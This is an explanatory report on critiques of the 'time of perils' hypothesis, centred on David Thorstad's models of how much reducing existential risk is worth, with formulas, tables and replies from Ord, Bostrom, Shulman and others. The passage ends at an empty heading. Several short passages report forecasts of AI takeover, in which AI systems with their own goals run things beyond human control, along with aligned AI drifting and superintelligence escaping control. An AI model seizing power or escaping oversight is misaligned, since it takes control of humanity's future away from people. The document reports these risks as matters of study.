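# Critiques of the claim that existential risk will soon fall sharply

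## What is claimed about the future course of existential risk

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have proposed versions of it. Since 2022, the philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University has argued that the usual case for giving existential risk priority over other problems depends heavily on the hypothesis, and that the arguments for the hypothesis are weak.

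An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it covers some outcomes in which people survive. Ord gave two examples in an interview with Andy Fitch: a catastrophe that damages the environment so badly that people have to live as foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and never loses power.

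Existential risk is usually estimated per century. Per-century risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens within a given century, if humanity reaches the start of it. These probabilities compound. At a steady 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in three of lasting five more centuries and about one in nine of lasting ten. At a steady 0.1%, the chance of lasting ten centuries is 99%. An estimate for this century alone is therefore of little use in predicting how long humanity will last.

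### Why survival looks so valuable

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) opens with Parfit's 1984 comparison of two wars. One kills 99% of the world's people, and nations fall and take centuries to recover. The other kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war many times worse, although the death tolls differ by only one percent of humanity, because it also destroys humanity's future, leaving nobody to have descendants or finish what earlier generations began.

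Ord told Fitch that a typical species lifespan would give humanity about a million more years, and that some species have lasted for hundreds of millions. The Earth should support life for roughly another billion years before the brightening sun makes it uninhabitable, and people who had learned to reach other stars could survive longer. About 10^10 people are alive today, and Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, mentions possible totals of 10^30, 10^40 and 10^50 future people.

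With numbers that large, even very small probabilities matter. The standard way to compare uncertain options is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. One chance in a trillion of saving 10^30 lives comes to 10^18 lives in expectation, a hundred million times the world's present population. Reasoning of this kind underlies the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value.

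It also lies behind much of longtermism, the view that what it is best to do now depends largely or mainly on effects on the far future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill state a strong version precisely. They hold that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near the best overall is also near the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. *High risk, low reward* notes that longtermism has drawn charitable money away from global health and poverty and towards causes such as existential risk.

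Anyone who counts all 10^30 lives as the benefit of preventing a catastrophe this century assumes that humanity, once past this century, will probably go on to have a long future. If the danger is just as great in every later century, most of those lives are unlikely to exist even if this catastrophe is prevented.

### The time of perils, from Sagan to Ord

People who think the danger is great but still expect a long future usually reconcile the two by claiming that the danger is temporary and that humanity will be safe if it survives this period. In *Pale blue dot*, Sagan (1994) applied this idea to other planets. He supposed that life evolves on many worlds, then intelligence emerges, and then science, which brings the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations limit what anyone may do with that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the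 others perish.

Sagan's story leaves out a third possibility, that a civilization survives one dangerous century after another without ever becoming safe, until its luck runs out. This report calls that possibility persistent risk, meaning that risk does not fall to a very low level and stay there. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone has given good reason to dismiss this possibility.

Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and wrote that if people act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive ...", after which its descendants could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes both passages and argues that the hinge claim is false. The hinge claim is related to the time of perils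 hypothesis, but it is about how much influence people have at a given time, while the hypothesis is about how much danger they are in. A century could be very dangerous without giving anyone much chance to reduce the danger.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is the fullest statement of the idea, and the one Thorstad most often has in mind. Ord dates the start of the dangerous period to the atomic bomb, when anthropogenic risk (risk from human activity) first exceeded natural risk, such as the risk from asteroids. He described the period to Fitch as a narrow ledge with a cliff on one side and a drop on the other, and said he believes it is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face. The next stage is what he calls existential security, in which humanity has avoided the present risks and built lasting safeguards. Humanity could then take centuries to decide what to do with its future.

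Ord puts the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He estimates the risk from natural causes at only about one in ten thousand over the next century, and attributes much of the remaining risk to engineered pandemics and to AI whose goals are not aligned with human ones.

Other estimates are similar. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilizational collapse by then at one half, though people might recover from a collapse. All of these are judgements, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Ord himself told Fitch that such probabilities involve more conjecture than scientists are used to. Thorstad takes 20% as a working figure for existential risk pessimism, the view that existential risk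 this century is very high. He asks what would follow if the pessimists were right, without defending the figure.

Some people close to AI development now give higher figures over much shorter periods. Paul Christiano, who did early work on training AI models from people's ratings of their answers and sits on the OpenAI Foundation board, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems with their own goals would run things on Earth and nobody could stop them, and he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. On a podcast a few days later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for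 himself, not for the board.

A takeover of that sort would plausibly count as an existential catastrophe even if most people survived, since humanity would have lost control of its future. But Christiano was talking about the next few years, and his figures don't cover how the risk changes after that. A 10% annual risk, if it persisted, would leave humanity about one chance in 38,000 of getting through a century. So the higher the near-term estimate, the more a long future for humanity depends on the risk falling soon.

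### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad begins by asking how much it is worth to survive one dangerous century if more of them follow. In Russian roulette, a player who is excused from one pull of the trigger but must then keep playing gains, on average, exactly one more round. Thorstad finds something similar when he models humanity as facing the same risk in every century. Preventing this century's catastrophe is then worth about one more century of human life, which is a lot but far from astronomical. The model originally comes from Ord, who defends the view Thorstad is criticizing.

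On Thorstad's models, pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, though most people would expect the opposite because large threats usually deserve more attention than small ones. He considers several ways a pessimist could restore the case, such as letting later centuries be more valuable than this one, and concludes that the best is the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high for a short time and then very low. Surviving the short time would then open up a long future, so the astronomical value thesis can be true alongside pessimism, provided that risk falls steeply enough and early enough.

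Pessimists think existential risk is high because people have developed technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad argues that, by the same reasoning, risk should be higher later on, since future technology will probably be far more powerful than today's. A pessimist who expects risk to drop therefore needs a separate argument that humanity will soon learn to manage what it invents.

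Ord's own remarks show the difficulty. He told Fitch that risks will arise at an ever greater pace because they stem from humanity's increasing power, and he looks to new institutions to supply the missing wisdom and patience. He describes what would have to happen for the risk to fall, but does not show that it will happen. Thorstad's point establishes that the predicted fall needs its own argument, but it does not prove that risk will rise. He writes only that the pessimists' argument "might be taken to suggest" higher risk in future. New technology can protect as well as destroy, and we cannot tell which effect will be greater from technological growth alone.

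Writers have proposed several causes for a sharp fall in existential risk, including mature technology, growing wealth, greater wisdom, the settlement of space, and AI that reliably does what its makers or humanity intend. *High risk, low reward* deals with wisdom, wealth and space. Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote, saying that the questions it raises are too difficult to address in one paper. This seriously limits what the article can show, because AI may well be the best candidate for causing such a fall.

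### What Thorstad claims, and what he grants

Thorstad (2022) first published the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a March 2022 working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. That August he posted an adapted version on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, and much of the early criticism appeared in the comments. A later version, *High risk, low reward*, was published in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. Others have since replied at length, including Rendall (2024) in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. Thorstad has continued the argument on his blog, Reflective Altruism, and in a book manuscript, *Beyond longtermism*.

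Thorstad's verdict on the hypothesis varies slightly between texts. In the 2022 working paper he called it "probably false", and in the journal article he called it "not well supported" and the arguments for it "inconclusive". Neither verdict amounts to a refutation. In a forum comment, he explained that he gives no probability for the hypothesis in his papers because he does not think the arguments in them justify one, and because he would rather let readers judge for themselves how badly the case for it fares.

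In a blunter blog post of December 2025, Thorstad says that the hypothesis is implausible before one looks at the evidence, and that the evidence is too thin to change this. He means a demanding version that combines four claims: risk this century is roughly 10–20%; it will drop within a few centuries; it will drop by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude; and it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years. He allows that weaker versions may be more plausible, and says that more and better direct arguments that risk will fall in this way would move him.

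He disputes the claim that work on existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, relieving poverty, but he does not conclude that such work is a waste. He thinks some of it may be worth paying for because it benefits people alive now, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

Many critics of longtermism attack its ethics. They reject expected value as a guide to decisions when the probabilities are tiny, or they deny that adding happy people to the future makes the world better. Thorstad instead grants both expected value theory and total population ethics for the sake of argument. Total population ethics holds that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so each additional happy life counts in its favour. He wants to persuade pessimists from premises they already accept,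 so his dispute with them is about the future level of risk rather than about values.

This concession leaves room for a reply, because under expected value theory a hypothesis that is probably false can still dominate a decision if enough would be at stake were it true. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell accordingly argues that calling the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive is not enough, since even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true would keep the expected stakes extremely high.

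## How far and how fast risk would have to fall

The constant-risk model that Thorstad took from Ord shows how much a pessimist has to assume about later centuries. Ord published a brief version in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Thomas Adamczewski, then an undergraduate, had written a longer explanation in 2017 based on Ord's unpublished draft. *High risk, low reward* calls it the Simple Model and extends it in several ways.

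### The Simple Model

The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk, r. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. The chance of getting through this century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through this one and the next is (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of humanity's future is therefore

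v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of human life. At 0.1% it is 999v.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting any later century. If f is 0.1, a risk of 20% becomes 18%. In general the chance of surviving the century rises by fr, which here is two percentage points. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. At 20% that is five centuries. The value of the action is the extra chance of survival times what survival is worth:

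fr × v/r = fv.

If the risk r is 20% per century, a 10% cut removes 2 percentage points. Survival is then worth five centuries, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century. If r is 0.2%, the same 10% cut removes only 0.02 percentage points, but survival is worth 500 centuries, so the cut is again worth a tenth of a century. The answer is the same at any level of risk because r cancels out.

Riley Harris, in a summary of Thorstad's paper, explains the result without algebra. If risk is high, humanity probably has a short future, so there is not much to save. Lower risk makes the future longer, but halving a risk that is already small reduces it by only a small amount. In the model these two effects offset each other exactly, so halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v.

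If ten billion people live in a century, a 1% cut in its risk is still worth about a hundred million lives. But tiny reductions are no longer better than every other use of money. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of an action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth. On the Simple Model, that action is worth a trillionth of the century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

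### Raising the value without a fall in risk

Measuring risk reduction in percentage points instead of fractions makes things worse for the pessimist. One might prefer percentage points because getting from 20% to 10% is probably much harder than getting from 2% to 1%. If f is the number of percentage points removed, the action is worth fv/r, because survival is worth v/r. Taking one point off a 20% risk is then worth 0.05v, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth ten times as much. The most an action can gain is still v, the value of removing all the risk.

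A more promising idea is that later centuries will be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad first assumes that value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first. A relative cut of f in this century's risk is then worth fv/r. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r^2. An appendix also covers cubic growth. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk under each assumption, if risk is the same in every century.

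| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

If the value of each century grows over time, cutting risk is worth more at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when risk is low. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% per century should value the cut about 11,000 times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%. This is because most of the value lies in distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk is 20% per century.

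People today may also be able to reduce risk in later centuries, for example by founding institutions that last. On the Simple Model, removing all risk from the next N centuries gains N centuries' worth of value. Thorstad also considers an action that cuts risk by a fraction f in every century, which is worth (v/r) × f/(1 − f). At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century's value. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45v, because it lowers the risk to 2% and raises the value of the future from 4v to 49v.

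The last figure is surprisingly low for such an extraordinary achievement because a steady risk of 2% per century would still drive humanity extinct in about 5,000 years on average. Removing all risk forever would have infinite value in the model, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

### The time of perils formula

The time of perils hypothesis replaces the constant r with two levels of risk: r for the N centuries of the perilous period, and a much lower post-peril risk from then on. Write V_safe for the expected value of the future once the perilous period is over. By the same sum as before, V_safe is v(1 − post-peril risk)/(post-peril risk). A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

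fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_safe.

The first term is the gain within the perilous period, and it cannot exceed fv. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Humanity then has probability (1 − r)^(N − 1) of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries and reaching a future worth V_safe. If reducing risk has astronomical value, nearly all of that value must come from the second term.

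Suppose risk is 20% per century during a perilous period of two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, and an action now cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The first term is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64)v, or 0.036v. V_safe is 999v, so the second term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 15.98v. The total is about 16v, 160 times what the Simple Model gives for the same action.

The prose of Thorstad's working paper and of the archived draft of the journal article gives 160 centuries for the same case. This is a mistake, since the formula and the table in both texts give 16v, and 160v is the value for a post-peril risk of 0.01%. Below is his table for the same 10% cut and present risk of 20%.

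| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The perilous period therefore has to be short, and the risk after it has to be very low. After 50 dangerous centuries, the value is back to 0.1v in every row, however safe the world then becomes, because the chance of surviving that long is almost zero. Falling short on one condition also makes the other stricter. Ten extra centuries of danger divide the second term by about nine, so the risk afterwards would have to be nearly ten times lower to give the same value.

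*High risk, low reward* illustrates the first condition with a comparison. If you faced a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, with a long and happy life to follow if you survived, it would make sense to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, your chance of surviving would be less than one in 10^35 whatever you did about today's risk, and you would do better to enjoy the days you had.

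If the perilous period is short, the ordinary intuition that a greater danger deserves more attention holds again. With N = 2 and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth about 16v if the present risk is 20%, but only about 2v if it is 2%. In general, the second term grows with r until r reaches 1/N. So pessimism about this century can strengthen the case for action if it is combined with optimism about the centuries soon after.

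Harris's two conditions are that the perilous period lasts under 50 centuries and that the later risk is under 1% per century. Barely meeting them would achieve very little. If the perilous period lasts 20 centuries (N = 20) and the later risk is 1% per century, the cut in risk is worth scarcely more than on the Simple Model.

How far risk would have to fall depends on what counts as astronomical value, and Thorstad sets no figure. Suppose it means that a 10% cut in risk is worth as much as a million centuries like the present one. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the value of each century doesn't grow, risk after that period would have to be about 1.6 in a hundred million per century. The risk in the bottom row of the table is already as low as Ord's estimate of natural risk alone. To reach that level, humanity would have to eliminate practically all the risk it creates for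 itself. To go much lower, it would also need protection from natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

### Growth after the danger has passed

The figures in that table assume that a century in the distant future is worth no more than this one. Thorstad called this assumption "bonkers" in the comments on his forum post, and he accepts that growth in value combined with a time of perils could give astronomical values. But he writes that once post-peril risk is as high as 1%, it is very hard to see how any further change to the model could make the cut in risk very valuable.

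One such change is cubic growth. A civilization that spreads in all directions at a constant speed settles a volume that grows with the cube of time, and its value might grow in proportion. Putting that into the time of perils formula, with N = 2 and a later risk of 1%, raises the value of the 10% cut from 1.6v to nearly ten million v. Linear growth would raise it to only about 160v. How far risk must fall therefore depends heavily on how fast value grows, and a pessimist who expects rapid expansion into space needs a much smaller fall than the table suggests.

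*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines the philosopher Christian Tarsney's model of this kind of expansion. Tarsney supposes that after a thousand years humanity starts to settle the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. He compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One buys 10,000 years of healthy life now, about what the best global health programmes achieve. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The second is better if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. That is a fifteenfold drop for someone who puts today's risk at 20%.

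Thorstad objects that settlers would not move on immediately from each star to the next. They would have plenty of land and resources, and little reason to leave until their planet became crowded. If that takes each colony a thousand years, and stars are five light-years apart, the frontier moves at only 0.5% of the speed of light. The threshold then drops to about 0.145% per century. This correction is reasonable, but the new threshold is still far less demanding than one in many millions.

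More fundamentally, Thorstad questions whether the population will grow at all. Birth rates are below replacement level in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no existential risk. If they are right, the future does not contain astronomical value to save. But demographers cannot say much about people living thousands of years from now, and Thorstad allows that digital minds might multiply in ways that humans do not.

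Steady exponential growth would help the pessimist even more. At a constant risk of 20%, the sum of future value becomes infinite if value grows by at least 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that such growth cannot continue indefinitely. If income per head kept growing at the 2.1% a year that some economists project for this century, the average person would have more than 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Value also need not grow as fast as wealth. Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad, but Thorstad doubts that Musk's well-being is a million times higher.

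But growth could matter even if it eventually stopped. One reader of the forum post pointed out that humanity now uses a tiny fraction of the sun's energy, and argued that value could rise a billionfold and then level off. Thorstad replied that he had not considered this pattern, called logistic growth, and encouraged the reader to work it out.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Arvo Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model in one-year steps and calculated the value of cutting risk by one part in ten thousand for five years. With a time of perils and no growth, the cut is worth about three days of the present world's value. With constant risk and logistic growth, it is worth 180 years. With a time of perils and cubic growth, it is worth about 55,000 years, some six million times as much as with a time of perils and no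 growth.

The middle figure is awkward for Thorstad, who presents the time of perils as the pessimist's best way out. A very large rise in value would be another way out, even if risk never fell. It would have to come soon, before persistent risk made survival unlikely, so the pessimist would still be making a bold prediction about the next few centuries. But Thorstad does not rule it out in the papers where he sets out his model.

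### Lapses, slopes and survivable catastrophes

Risk also has to stay low. Thorstad points out that if a single generation runs a 10% risk, a hundred thousand others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. No generation can force its successors to be careful, and a careless generation would bear only a small part of the loss.

A rare return to high risk weakens the argument less than this suggests. Muñoz Morán added a second dangerous period after the first and found that it lowered the value of reducing risk today by only about 18%, because a later century with a 20% risk removes only a fifth of the value that lies beyond it. But the hypothesis fails if such lapses are frequent. One century with a 20% risk in every 2,200 does about as much damage as a steady risk of 0.01% per century.

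In the formula, risk also falls in a single step, although a gradual decline seems more likely. A slow decline has much the same effect as a longer perilous period. If risk approaches zero quickly enough, humanity has some chance of never dying out, which is impossible under any constant risk above zero. The formula also treats r as known. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post about Thorstad's work, complains that Thorstad neglects uncertainty about r, which Tarsney takes into account.

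*High risk, low reward* leaves out catastrophes that people survive, noting that on many natural approaches, including them would not make reducing risk more important. This seems right for a catastrophe that leaves people with a poorer but still decent future, since less is lost than in extinction. But preventing a permanent tyranny under which most lives are worse than no life at all would be worth more than preventing extinction, and the longer the regime could last, the more it would be worth. If such regimes are a large part of existential risk, the extinction-only model could seriously understate the value of reducing it.

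### Cumulative and background risk

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies the same reasoning to some well-known calculations, including one by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, there will be about 10^16 future lives. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth at least a hundred million lives.

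Thorstad points out that the risk in this calculation is the cumulative probability of a catastrophe at any time in ten million centuries, whereas people today mostly influence the risk in their own century and perhaps a few after it. Even the tiny reduction in cumulative risk that would give humanity a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long would require a constant risk of less than about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the pessimist's 20%.

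In the other calculation, from 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimate the value of protecting humanity from biological catastrophe. They imagine spending 250 billion dollars to reduce the risk by 1%, with a million years of life for ten billion people at stake. On their most favourable assumptions, which include a 2% chance per century of such a catastrophe, each year of life saved costs about 12 cents.

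Thorstad objects that this calculation leaves out background risk, the danger from everything else. Humanity may survive a pandemic but die out in some other catastrophe a century or two later. If total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to 50 dollars per year of life. If the money reduces biological risk only in this century, rather than in every century as the original calculation assumes, it rises to 250 dollars. He estimates that the best global health programmes cost about 100 dollars per year of life.

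Even after this large correction, biosecurity is within a factor of three of the best alternative. The estimate of biological risk matters just as much. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also used two other methods, which gave far lower probabilities. With those probabilities, the corrected cost ranges from about $35,000 to over $3 million.

Both corrections depend on risk staying high. If humanity will be safe after this century, then lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 lowers cumulative risk by nearly the same amount, and Bostrom's arithmetic is about right. Background risk would also threaten the people saved from a pandemic for only a short time. Thorstad says that the paper largely sets the time of perils hypothesis aside, so the paper cannot count as separate evidence against the hypothesis. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that his corrections cancel the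 huge value of the future only if it is almost impossible for risk to fall to nearly zero.

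## Whether more advanced technology would make civilization safe

Most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from technology, but one argument for the time of perils hypothesis is that technology will eventually remove that risk. According to this argument, there are only so many dangerous discoveries to make, and defences against them will come in time. Once a civilization has made all the discoveries and built all the defences, invention will pose no new dangers.

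The end point of this process is technological maturity, which Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) defines as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level that could ever feasibly be reached.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls, some grey ones and no black ones. Bostrom attributes the lack of black balls to luck, since nobody has been especially careful.

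Even if the urn is finite and the drawing must end someday, humanity may be unlikely to survive that long. Suppose each remaining ball has one chance in a thousand of being fatal. Humanity would then have about a 37% chance of surviving to the end if a thousand balls remain, and about one chance in 22,000 if ten thousand remain. Nobody knows how many balls remain or how likely each is to be fatal, and the argument from maturity works only if the total danger left in the urn is fairly small.

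For more advanced technology to make civilization safe, defences must also catch up. A technology's danger can depend on what people have already invented. An engineered virus, for example, threatens a world without good detection and protective equipment far more than a world that has them. Bostrom therefore describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers an easy means of destruction and closing when protection becomes affordable. He recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to shorten the gap between them. If every weapon has an effective defence, the danger exists only during these gaps, and a civilization that had every technology at once would be safe.

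### Shulman's list

Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom about races to develop AI, made the argument more concrete in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum essay that argues that existential risk will persist. He thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, and he lists seven developments that would cause this.

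Wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters. Ord estimates that natural risk is already tiny, so this immunity would mainly affect how low total existential risk could eventually fall.

Against pathogens, Shulman expects cheap detection everywhere, along with barriers and sterilization. This matters much more, because Ord attributes a large part of present risk to engineered pandemics. It is also fairly clear how barriers would help, since even a cleverly designed pathogen has to reach people physically, and a good filter or protective suit works even if nobody has identified the pathogen. The essay Shulman criticizes accepts that better suits and germ-killing lights could greatly reduce the risk.

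Advanced technology would also protect neutral countries from nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. A nuclear war could still devastate the countries fighting it, but it would no longer starve everyone else. Cheap local production would shorten supply chains, which would remove the danger that a catastrophe kills only some people but leaves the survivors unable to rebuild the economy.

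Two more items are space settlement, as protection against local disasters, and aligned AI, as a defence against misaligned AI. The last is the political ability to keep a policy in force indefinitely, which Shulman thinks advanced technology will make possible. His example is a system of AI police that spends billions of years enforcing treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction. He expects the world to move between arrangements until it settles into a stable one.

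Another commenter asked how much risk would remain in such a state. Shulman answered about one in a million per century, roughly the risk he assigns to encounters with alien civilizations. He made an exception for the possibility that we live in a computer simulation whose operators might switch it off, which he called a hole in the argument. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and one in a million afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000v under the time of perils formula. That is a hundred times the highest figure in Thorstad's table.

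The list makes it plausible that risk would fall, but it doesn't by itself support a figure as low as one in a million. Wealth, local production, protection from nuclear winter and space settlement mostly help people survive a disaster or recover from it. They would help much less against an enemy that set out to find the survivors. To get near one in a million, Shulman has to rely on the pathogen defences, aligned AI and stable policies all working for a very long time. He puts the chance of reaching such a robust state at over 50%, which is a judgement about everything on the list taken together.

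### The record so far

Technology has made people much safer by some measures. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold over the past ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen in the last two centuries. Technology has also reduced the small existential risk from nature, but so far it has added a much larger risk of its own. On Ord's estimates, total existential risk is now more than a thousand times the natural risk, and nearly all of the difference is due to technology.

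*The discount rate is not zero* gives three reasons to expect this upward pressure to continue. Old threats linger. Nuclear weapons need guarding decades after their invention, and an AI system that starts out aligned might not stay that way. People also keep creating new threats, including several in the past hundred years. Finally, dangerous technologies become cheaper and easier to use, as gene editing has. A commenter adds that lingering threats grow with the number of people who have access to them. The world might tolerate the risk from ten high-security laboratories but not from a hundred, and a cold war among twenty nuclear powers would need far heavier policing than one between two.

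In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would confer and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI itself escapes control. On this view, the technology that speeds humanity towards maturity also puts more dangerous technologies within reach of small groups.

The essay estimates the long-run risk at about one in 10,000 per year, which would give humanity another 8,200 years on average. This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that today's risk is at most ten times the long-run average. The three pressures do not establish that assumption. They are reasons to doubt that risk will fall to zero, but they are compatible with a fall by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

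The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the optimistic view. The two superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the essay treats the danger of nuclear war as much lower now than in the Cold War, partly because of new institutions and norms. According to Bostrom, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed to have had one. So people can bring a dangerous technology under partial control after inventing it. But they have been able to threaten their own survival for less than a century, and at this stage a temporary rise in risk would look much the same as the start of a long one.

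### Whether defence must win

A mature civilization would have the best possible weapons as well as the best possible defences, and the definition of maturity does not determine which would prevail. Bostrom allows that destruction may have the advantage even then, and he suspects that no technology can protect against nuclear weapons. If protection is impossible and people keep the dangerous capability, the world becomes what he calls "permanently vulnerable".

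His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce because of how nature works, not because of anything physicists chose. In the alternative history, secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would soon have made the same discovery. No government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Among billions of people, some would have used the bomb out of hatred, for extortion, under a delusion or just to see what would happen.

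In a biological version that is more relevant to survival, Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people working for a year could make an agent that kills billions after a single release. Civilization would then probably last only a few years under anything like present institutions. Making people more benevolent would help surprisingly little. He thinks halving the number of would-be attackers might reduce the risk from technologies like this by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might require anywhere from one attacker to many thousands to devastate civilization, so halving the supply of attackers makes the difference only if the number needed lies between the old supply and the new one.

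Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology is possible, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. He also sets his threshold for devastation well below extinction, at any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. So a world could be permanently vulnerable in this sense and still have a low existential risk.

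The thought experiments show that defence is not guaranteed to beat offence, and the balance between them probably varies by technology. Barriers might stop every possible pathogen while no shield ever stops a nuclear explosion. This is a problem for the argument from maturity, because the total risk is at least as high as the risk from the worst technology that remains undefended.

#### Defences that double as weapons

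*High risk, low reward* borrows an example from Ord in which the defence is itself a danger. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, as one wiped out the big land animals at the end of the Cretaceous. People can stockpile food now, but full protection would require the ability to deflect large asteroids, which could also be used to push one towards the Earth. According to the paper, leading pessimists think research into deflection is a bad idea because they expect military and mining uses of the technology to create more danger than the technology removes.

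The arithmetic supports them. *The discount rate is not zero* suggests a chance of about one in a million that an asteroid will cause human extinction this century. A perfect deflection system would remove that risk, but it would still increase the overall risk if it had more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing such an impact. Because that threshold is so low, asteroids are an unusually good example for Thorstad. Engineered pandemics pose a much larger risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could use air filters, which defend against them, to cause mass deaths. The asteroid example is better evidence against the first item on Shulman's list, comprehensive immunity to natural disasters, because people cannot have that immunity unless they also keep reliable control of the technology that protects them.

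#### Policing what defence cannot stop

Where no physical defence is good enough, a civilization would have to prevent the attack. Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. To show how far policing might go, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for suspicious activity. If the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. Policing alone would not be enough, because a state that perfectly controlled its citizens could still start a war, and some technologies would reward whichever state attacked first.

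Bostrom thinks that the combination would stabilize most vulnerabilities, so that research could safely continue even if the urn contains black balls. This resembles the last item on Shulman's list, but it changes the argument because safety now comes from institutions that advanced technology makes possible. Bostrom counts institutional designs as technologies, so a mature civilization would presumably know the best ones, but it might still fail to adopt them. The combination also carries a risk, since a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

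### State risk and transition risk

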